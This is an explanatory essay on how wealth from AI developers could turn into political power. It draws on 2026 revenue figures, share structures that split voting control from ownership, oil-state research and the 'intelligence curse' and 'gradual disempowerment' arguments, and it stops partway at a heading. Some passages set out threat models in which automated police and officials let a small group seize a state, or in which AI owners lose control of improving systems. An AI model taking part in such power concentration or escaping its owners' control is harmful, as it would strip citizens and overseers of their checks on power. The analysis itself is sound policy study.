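# How wealth from AI could shift political power, and what changes when governments help run AI labs

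## AI wealth, political power and what it means to control AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, or labs, are the organisations that train the most capable AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Training and running these models takes so much computing power that few organisations can pay for it, and most of the income goes to a small group of companies. Economic concentration means that a few firms or people hold a large share of income or assets. Political power is the ability to decide, or reliably sway, what a state does with its laws, money and force. Whether AI wealth would turn into political power is disputed. Governments complicate this question because they can coerce developers, buy shares in them or run projects with them, and each of these steps changes who controls the technology.

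### Who earns the money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell little besides AI, so their accounts show most clearly how much money AI brings in. Anthropic's revenue "run rate" was $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a news report that drew on the company's filing for its share sale. A run rate projects recent sales over twelve months, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the money actually received. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

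OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and its figures reach the press mostly through unnamed sources. Such sources told The Wall Street Journal that its revenue run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook (republished in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Another unnamed source put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, compared with about $17 billion at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported the $10 billion figure but warned that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

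The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI have so far grown rich from the rising price of their shares rather than from profits, and both companies made operating losses in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its net loss for the nine months to the end of the third quarter was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares and that became more valuable as the company did. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to CNBC's sources, as cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Both companies have also promised much of their future income to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic has committed about $895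 billion, of which some $70 billion falls due within a year, and OpenAI has committed around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 put a public price on those expectations. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. That was the largest stock-market debut on record, unless one counts the additional shares SpaceX sold around its June listing. Anthropic also planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims. The first day's closing price of $97.17 raised those values to about $1.3 trillion and $1.8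 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026); the $2 trillion in many headlines reflects a peak earlier that day. By 3 December the shares were 45% above the offer price. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, was set by a much smaller group of buyers in a private funding round.

Even larger sums pass through the companies that build the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four of these companies' forecasts for capital spending (buildings, chips and other lasting equipment) in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times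 figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

None of these 2026 figures should be treated as audited. US securities rules require listed companies to have their annual accounts audited, but allow them to publish figures for part of a year without an audit. Anthropic's numbers are its own statements, for which it is legally liable. The capital-spending totals for the year are company forecasts, and most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

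### The same sums beside a state

The US federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, according to the Treasury figures in WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). A Treasury official put the $1.99 trillion deficit at 6.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, but declined to give the GDP estimate used. These figures imply a GDP of about $32.1 trillion (1.99 ÷ 0.062).

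| Measure | Amount | Basis | Share of federal receipts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic run rate, October 2026 | $81bn | company filing | 81 ÷ 5,400 = 1.5% | 0.25% |
| OpenAI run rate, November 2026 | $50bn | unnamed sources | 50 ÷ 5,400 = 0.9% | 0.16% |
| The two together | $131bn | sum of the above | 131 ÷ 5,400 = 2.4% | 0.41% |
| Capital spending of four firms, 2026 | $720–740bn | company forecasts | 13.3–13.7% | 2.2–2.3% |

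The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for about six and a half days of federal spending, and is about a tenth of what the government spent on servicing its debt. The companies are small compared with the federal budget, and a treasury would collect only part of their income in tax. The four firms' capital spending is much larger, though it is spread around the world and covers more than AI. It can't be added to the two developers' revenue, because much of that revenue goes straight to the owners of data centres.

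The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to double between five and six times to equal today's federal receipts. That could happen quickly or not at all. Anthropic's nine-month revenue doubled nearly four times in a year, but its quarterly growth then slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, and OpenAI's run rate did not grow for two months. Investors are betting on rapid growth, valuing the two companies at about 23 times their combined run rate, based on Anthropic's first closing price and OpenAI's latest valuation.

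### What it means to control an AI developer

A person who owns part of a developer does not necessarily control what it does. Control has several parts, and different people can hold each of them. Five questions pull the parts separate:

1. Who receives the profits?
2. Who appoints and dismisses the managers?
3. Who decides what the developer trains and releases?
4. Who may use the most capable version, and for what?
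5. Who can see inside, and so check the models, the safety tests and the accounts?

In company law, a cash-flow right is a claim on a company's profits or on the value of its shares, and a control right is the power to appoint managers, or to decide or veto what the company does. An ordinary share carries some of both. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and an investor buys 60 of them. She receives 60% of any dividend and wins every vote that needs a simple majority. Now suppose that, before she buys, the founders issue themselves one special share that pays nothing but carries 50.1% of all votes. She still receives 60% of the dividends, but she has only about 30% of the votes (60% of the remaining 49.9%), so the founders can outvote her on everything.

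Governments can also separate income from control. A state that bought a tenth of the company in non-voting shares would collect a tenth of the dividends but have no say in its decisions, which matters for proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies. A golden share, a token holding that carries a special right such as a veto over a sale, would give the state some control but almost no income.

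Anthropic's share structure separates voting control from economic ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which carry a claim on the company's value and one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. All Class A holders together have the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained. The founders' economic stake is about 10% of the company.

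However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It holds this power through another special class of stock, Class T, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, and would have to work through the directors they appoint. The list of the largest shareholders therefore shows little about who could replace Anthropic's managers, which depends on the trust and the board.

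Share classes do less to determine who controls the training, use and inspection of AI. When Anthropic listed its shares, chief executive Dario Amodei pledged that the company would take as long as it needed over training and release to be confident that its systems were safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The voting structure offers some protection from investor pressure because investors cannot vote the leadership out. It offers no protection from a government, which can restrict a company by law, withhold contracts or threaten to do either without owning shares.

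The ability to use a model depends partly on physically possessing it. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A developer that keeps the weights can sell the public a restricted version and give a fuller one to its own staff or a few customers. A stock-market listing makes a developer's accounts and ownership public but does not let outsiders examine its models. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, currently made up of two directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. What such a committee learns need not reach shareholders, the public or the state.

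### From wealth to political power

A rich company can have little political power. It may have to obey laws it dislikes and pay taxes it opposed, and it has no police or army. To show that wealth has become political power, one has to show that a state acted differently because of it. Three claims describe how AI income could have that effect:

- **AI income frees governments from their citizens.** A state that can live on AI revenue no longer depends on its people's work and taxes and loses its reasons to serve them, an effect that the writers Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.
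- **A company outgrows its government.** A developer whose technical lead lasts long enough could gather more wealth and capability than the state that is supposed to regulate it.
- **Money buys policy.** AI companies and their owners spend on elections and lobbying until laws and officials favour them.

The government becomes stronger in the claim about citizens, but weaker in the claim about a company outgrowing it. The claim about bought policy does not require any change in the relative size of companies and states, and could hold at today's revenues.

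Specialists in AI risk take the general danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's ratings and reasons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who said they knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or societal harm on a similar scale, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

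The experts gave the centralisation of power an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Only three risks scored higher, all at 3.49, so the order among the four means little. On average, the experts estimated an 18.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. When the whole panel picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included the centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

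The meaning of the 18% is less clear than it seems, because the full category was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and its definition covered the concentration of both power and resources. An expert who expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor could have given the same rating as one who expected a small group to capture the state. The result therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely economic concentration is to lead to concentrated political power, or the reverse. The financial threshold of $100 billion is also low for this subject, at less than half of what the four big technology firms spent on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

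Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their panel members studied AI risks but were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do. Some participants had put themselves forward, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Centralisation of power was one of the risks the experts disagreed about more, since it has no historical base rate. The figures summarise what the panel believed in late 2025, before most of the revenue growth of 2026.

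Many of the experts who gave written reasons expected the risk to persist because of economies of scale in computing, the advantages of access to the best models, and feedback between commercial and political power. The study also cites other work on two mechanisms that the survey did not test. One is that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation. The other is that power is spread as widely as it is today because economies and states need people's labour, thinking and consent. On that account, strikes, consumer choices and votes would lose force as AI took over more of what people provide.

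## Oil states and the claim that AI revenue would free governments from their citizens

Some governments already depend on income that few of their citizens help produce. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other Middle Eastern countries, oil sales have at times brought in more than half of state revenue. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they depend mainly on rents (income above what it takes to keep an asset in use) and much less on taxes. Nearly all governments in the region have been authoritarian since independence. If oil money helped keep them authoritarian, AI money might have a similar effect elsewhere.

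### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that states, companies and other powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in charge, by voting or revolting. A government that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it gains by building schools, roads and courts. Companies also have reason to treat workers well when workers are scarce, which is why Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers high salaries and free meals. As people become better off, they gain bargaining power and can demand still more.

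AI would undo this in stages. Companies would stop hiring junior staff, then lay off people at higher and higher levels, until AI did almost every job more cheaply than a person could. Companies would then gain nothing by employing people, and states would gain no tax revenue by educating them. Money would flow to the owners of AI systems and of the land, energy and computing power those systems need, and the state would tax these owners instead. The intelligence curse is this loss of any incentive to invest in people. Without wages, people would also have little bargaining power.

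A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human to do them. Most parents, for instance, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept this but think it does not answer the harder question of who would still have a reason to pay for the school.

Drago and Laine would start to worry that the curse had begun when taxes on AI companies and their suppliers made up a share of government revenue similar to what corporate taxes or oil supply now. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The United States is a long way from that point. Thirty per cent of last year's federal receipts would be $1.62 trillion, and raising that much at the federal corporate tax rate of 21% would take $7.7 trillion of taxable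 profit. That is 24% of GDP, and about 59 times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. AI's share of revenue could also rise if receipts from wages fell.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse in oil states. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and carry its weapons. A government that shared AI income through a universal basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

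### States without taxpayers, soldiers or officials

A few months earlier, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a broader argument. It distinguishes the explicit influence people have through votes, strikes and consumer choices from the implicit influence they have because institutions cannot run without them and so must serve them tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

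For states, they draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers pushed them towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. AI could reduce this dependence in three areas:

- **Taxes.** If AI systems produce most of the output, they also generate most of the revenue, and the state has less reason to develop its citizens' skills.
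- **Force.** A government cannot safely antagonise the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. They could also allow a state to stop unrest before it spread, or a small group to seize the state itself.
- **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. AI systems that drafted and interpreted legislation would remove some of that discretion, and might make the law too complex for citizens to follow without AI help.

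This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because rival states were doing so and because it cost less than human staff. They might also like that AI officials, if they stayed under control, would not build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. In the milder version, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but votes have less effect on what the state does. In the extreme version, the state comes to treat its citizens as an inconvenience to manage.

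Drago and Laine mostly picture human owners and officials who stay in charge and lose interest in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the people at the top could lose control too, because politicians would come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is.

### A ruler's budget

A small model shows which parts of the argument the conclusion rests on. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate anything about a real country. A ruler spends g per person on schools, roads and courts. Each person then produces a·k·√g, where k is a constant and a measures how much human labour still matters: 1 means as much as today, and 0 means that AI does all the work. The square root means that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The ruler taxes output at a rate t and keeps whatever he does not spend:

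kept = t·a·k·√g − g

He does best by raising g until one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of tax. That happens when t·a·k ÷ (2√g) = 1, so the best g is (t·a·k ÷ 2)². The table uses t = 0.3 and k = 20. Its last two columns add a rule that voters remove any ruler who spends less than 4 per person.

| Importance of labour (a) | Best g for the ruler | Tax collected | Kept | Kept if g must be at least 4 | What the minimum costs the ruler |
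|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −2.8 | 2.89 |

Without the minimum, a tenfold drop in the importance of labour (a) cuts spending (g) a hundredfold, because g is proportional to the square of a.

The minimum changes this. When a is 0.1, the ruler would like to spend 0.09 but has to spend 4. That spending brings in only 1.2 in tax, so the other 2.8 must come from another source, such as a tax on AI companies. If that money is available, people keep their schools even though their work is worth almost nothing to the treasury. The conclusion that governments would abandon their citizens therefore also requires that voters lose the power to enforce the minimum. The last column gives a reason to think rulers would try to make that happen. A ruler gains nothing by escaping the voters at a = 1, but gains 2.89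 per person at a = 0.1. Whether he could escape them depends on courts, elections and armies, which the model leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about soldiers and officials gives a reason why the voters' power might fail.

Oil also differs from AI in this model. Suppose the ruler receives an extra income R per person from an oil field. He now keeps R + t·a·k·√g − g. Because he receives R whatever he spends, the best g is the same as before, and a greedy ruler still gains by educating his taxpayers.

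Oil money can lower g only if something else changes too, most likely politics. Educated citizens may be better at organising against the ruler, and a ruler with oil has more to lose if they succeed. If each unit of g carries an expected political cost c, the best g becomes (t·a·k ÷ (2 + 2c))². With a = 1 and c = 1, g falls to 2.25, as it does when labour loses half its importance. Oil could lower g by raising c, but AI would also lower a.

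### The statistical evidence on oil

Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea of the rentier state. In Beblawi's definition, which many of them accept, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it. Most of the early evidence came from case studies in a region with hardly any democracies, so it could not show whether oil affected democracy.

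Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using 2,183 yearly observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 as the most democratic, and measured oil dependence as fuel exports divided by GDP. His regression related the democracy score to oil dependence five years earlier. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

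Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower (standard error 0.005). A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private producers. When Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the oil estimate shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

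Ross also tested explanations for this link and found only weak support for the one that matters most to the AI argument, that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. States that relied more on taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic a year later, but this effect disappeared when Ross used a gap of two or three years. Adding reliance on these taxes to the regression reduced the oil estimate by 17%, while adding government consumption reduced it by 7% and military spending by 6%. Most of the link between oil and authoritarian rule therefore remained unexplained. Ross also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

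A larger problem is that Kuwait differs from Portugal in far more than oil, and a comparison between them may reflect those other differences. Researchers often address this with fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline and so compare it mainly with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies covered too few years and ignored lasting differences between countries. They gathered data going back to 1800 and tracked how democracy changed within each country as its resource income rose and fell. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, democracy declined with resource wealth in 8 and rose with it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. In their main statistical model, a fixed-effects model of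 163 countries, they found a small positive association between oil income and democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the same model on the same data and got identical results. They then allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, and found that oil had held back democracy in the later period. Simple counts show the same change. The table gives the yearly chance of a country becoming a democracy, by oil income per person.

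| Period | Less than $100 of oil income | More than $100 | Less than $500 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

A yearly chance of 3.70% compounds to about 53% over twenty years, and one of 1.56% to about 27%. The rate among all oil producers hardly changed between the two periods. The gap opened because democracy spread quickly in the rest of the world but little among the oil states.

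Andersen and Ross also objected that the country-by-country analysis did not compare oil states with countries without oil. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which Haber and Menaldo had counted as evidence against a curse, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Andersen and Ross set the break at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they set it at 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. Even among authoritarian oil producers after 1984, they calculated that oil explained only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores. They believe their models understate the effect because the models average together dictatorships, where oil seems to matter, and democracies,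 where it does not. In a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross still thought that progress depended on finding new data, including data from within countries.

### Who received the oil money

Andersen and Ross's explanation for the timing bears directly on AI. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies, known as the Seven Sisters, controlled most oil production outside the West and kept most of the rents. Governments in the developing world then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They argue that this money helped authoritarian rulers withstand the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s.

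Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove their claim about nationalisation, because the data on it are too poor. Governments also took ownership of the oil at about the time its price jumped, in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, and the regressions cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Some support comes from Jones Luong and Weinthal's *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), a book on the oil-producing states of the former Soviet Union. In Andersen and Ross's summary, it argues that oil wealth leads to harmful outcomes only when the government dominates the industry.

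On this account, the US AI industry in 2026 looks more like oil in the 1950s than in the 1980s. Private companies receive the income, and the government gets what it can collect in tax. If the comparison holds, AI wealth will not free a government from depending on its citizens until the government captures much more of that wealth. It could do so, for example, by taking a large shareholding in the companies or nationalising them.

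This is a problem for proposals that the state take AI profits and share them out. Redistribution would replace lost wages, but it would also make people depend more on the state's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens came to live on payments from the state, they would no longer fund the government, and the government would gain economic leverage over them. The design of the payments may matter. A fund that pays every resident directly, as Alaska's does from oil income, leaves officials less room to reward supporters than a budget they can spend as they like.

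Private ownership also has drawbacks. Andersen and Ross found "little to admire" in how the major oil companies behaved in developing countries before the 1970s. If companies keep the AI income, the danger is that they can outgrow the state or buy influence over it, rather than that the state can ignore its citizens.

### Norway and other exceptions

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. Its oil fund, which invests the state's oil income, was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote in 2025. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, on why other countries would find this hard to copy. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and already had a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and an active press.

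Wider evidence also suggests that it matters whether a country was democratic before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whose 2019 study Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross likewise cite research finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

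Wealth also seems to protect countries from oil's effect on democracy. Ross used his model to estimate what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports began to export $10 billion of oil a year. Over five years, it would lose 0.93 points on his ten-point democracy scale if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if its average income were $8,000. He noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

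The history of oil states is fairly reassuring about what an AI windfall alone would do to the United States. It is more worrying for authoritarian countries, where governments could use AI income, as others have used oil income, to avoid opening up.

Norway is only a partial test, though, because it can't show how a democracy would fare if most of the state's money came from a single asset. Its fuel exports were 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and it still draws most of its public revenue from other sources. Norway's example may also be hard to repeat if good institutions have to be in place before the money comes. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries will be in Norway's position when AI income arrives, since 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide.

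Other exceptions don't fit the Norwegian pattern. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011), a survey of the economic research, counts Botswana as a success alongside Norway. Botswana is much poorer than Norway, and it topped Ross's list of states that rely on exports of non-fuel minerals. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that in Latin America, countries with oil had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

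Oil-rich dictatorships have also differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Eibl and Hertog, two scholars of oil states. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy loyalty with public services.

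In the model, the threat of revolt sets a minimum g where there are no voters to do so. Drago and Laine think this protection would not last, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. Their pessimism about dictatorships therefore depends mainly on a forecast about how AI will be used in policing and war, and the history of oil states provides little evidence for it.

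### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Beblawi's definition only partly fits AI. Like oil companies, AI companies employ few people relative to their revenue. But the state does not receive AI income directly, and many of the customers are domestic. An oil exporter can sell abroad whatever happens to its own people, while an AI company needs businesses and households that can afford its services. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP. A government that let its citizens grow poor would therefore also reduce its own AI revenue.

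Drago and Laine answer that the economy could eventually do without ordinary customers. States and the owners of land, energy, robots and computing power would still have goals, such as military strength or colonising Mars, and could trade with one another to pursue them. This is possible in principle, but it describes an economy in which AI already does almost everything, so it has little bearing on the years before that, when companies would still be selling to people with wages.

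AI also costs far more to keep running than a producing oil well. Chips wear out or become outdated, so developers must keep buying them. Skilled staff can resign or refuse particular tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both make operating losses, so they have revenue but little of what economists call rent. The rents may be going to chip makers and data-centre owners, and competition between developers could pass much of the remaining gain to customers.

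AI could be more dangerous than oil in one respect, because it might remove a government's need for soldiers, officials and skilled workers, which no oil boom has done. The regressions cover only governments that received a windfall while they still needed people's work. Even if researchers settled the question about oil, the most alarming part of the argument, about what would happen if that work lost its value, would remain untested.

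A commenter on the web forum LessWrong thought that Norway and the Congo differed in too many ways for the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* to show that good institutions alone had made the difference. The commenter also found the whole scenario implausible because it seemed to assume that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous, and that a few owners would then hold equally capable systems in a stable balance. If AI kept improving, the owners might lose control of it themselves. Drago and Laine partly allow for this when they write that humans would probably remain in control "at least for a while".

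*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and other gradual scenarios for assuming, often without saying so, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. In the model, a stall would leave *a* at some middle value. At *a* = 0.5 the ruler still spends 2.25 per person, which is a quarter of what he spent before but 25 times what he would spend at *a* = 0.1. A long pause would also give voters time to secure the minimum in law while they still had bargaining power.

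Both objections concern how far and how fast human work loses its value, which can be measured. Workers' share of US GDP has stayed close to 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They propose tracking it alongside a separate estimate of AI's share of GDP and the number of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A lasting fall in workers' share would be evidence that human work is losing its value, the part of the argument that cannot be tested by studying oil states. Tax data would show whether the state was collecting the income that workers had lost.

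## The East India Company and the claim that a company could outgrow its government

If private companies keep the income from AI, one of them might outgrow the government that is supposed to regulate it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the boldest version of this claim, suggesting that a leading AI developer could become "much richer than the rest of the world combined". No company is close to that today. Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any company, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to 0.6% of world output.

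### How a small lead could become a large one

The reasoning behind the claim comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Better robots would follow, and automated factories could then build more robots and factories without needing human workers. Each increase in output would add to the supply of labour, which would increase output again. The growth rate would therefore keep rising, whereas modern economies have mostly grown at a fairly steady annual rate.

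Accelerating growth turns a head start into a widening gap. Suppose the size of an economy after time t is e^(tⁿ), and A is one unit of time ahead of B on the same curve. If n = 1, growth is steady and A is always e¹, or about 2.7, times as large as B. If n = 2, growth accelerates and the ratio becomes:

A ÷ B = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

A is then 20 times as large as B at t = 1 and almost 150 times as large at t = 2, although its only advantage is that it started earlier.

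*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers this as a toy example and applies it to companies as well as countries. It adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by buying up scarce minerals, filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its own favor.

The acceleration is disputed. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, acknowledges that most economists do not expect even artificial general intelligence (AGI) to speed up growth very much. AGI here means AI that can do both mental and physical work.

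### The arithmetic for one firm

If the rest of the world produces $120 trillion a year, its economy is 1,200 times as large as a firm with $100 billion of revenue, which is a little more than Anthropic's run rate. If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year and the firm multiplies its revenue by m each year, the firm catches up after ln(1,200) ÷ ln(m ÷ 1.03) years.

| Firm's growth | m | Years until equal | Output of the rest of the world by then |
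|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.3 | 30.5 | $295tn |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 10.7 | $165tn |
| Tenfold every year | 10 | 3.1 | $132tn |

Whether a company could outgrow its government depends almost entirely on how long its growth rate lasts. Anthropic's recent growth shows that a small company can grow tenfold in a year. The last row requires three more consecutive years of tenfold growth, the third of which would take the company from $10 trillion to $100 trillion.

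The table also compares firms' revenue with GDP, which counts only value added. A firm's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers, so its contribution to GDP is much smaller than its sales. If the firm in the example paid $60 billion of its $100 billion to chip makers and data-centre owners, its value added would be $40 billion. Starting from $40 billion would delay the crossing by about four years at 30% growth, but by only five months at tenfold growth.

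What customers can pay also limits a developer's growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world GDP. A developer that replaced every worker and charged employers exactly what they had paid in wages would therefore receive about half of world output, and it would have to pay for its chips and power out of that. To outgrow everyone else, it would also need to own the mines, factories and robots.

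### Why the firm would need a lasting monopoly

Forethought describes how a company might outgrow its government. The company would first gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI computing power. It would use this monopoly to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up, while lobbying the government and fighting antitrust cases.

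The company could not buy that much capital, since the rest of the world's stock is worth about $400 trillion. It would have to start with, say, $1 trillion of equipment that could build more of itself. That stock would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in nine months ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). Forethought itself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything.

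The piece concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. A later note rates that outcome as somewhat more likely, because AI might already have improved far beyond AGI by the time the company began to build.

Competition would stop the process by moving the gains to customers. If several developers offer similar systems, a German manufacturer that uses AI to design robots can choose the cheapest and keep most of the profit. A sole supplier could charge nearly as much as the AI was worth to the manufacturer. Selling AI also helps rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A company could refuse sales that helped its rivals, and more easily than a country full of competing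 businesses could, but it would give up income each time.

### How long AI leads have lasted

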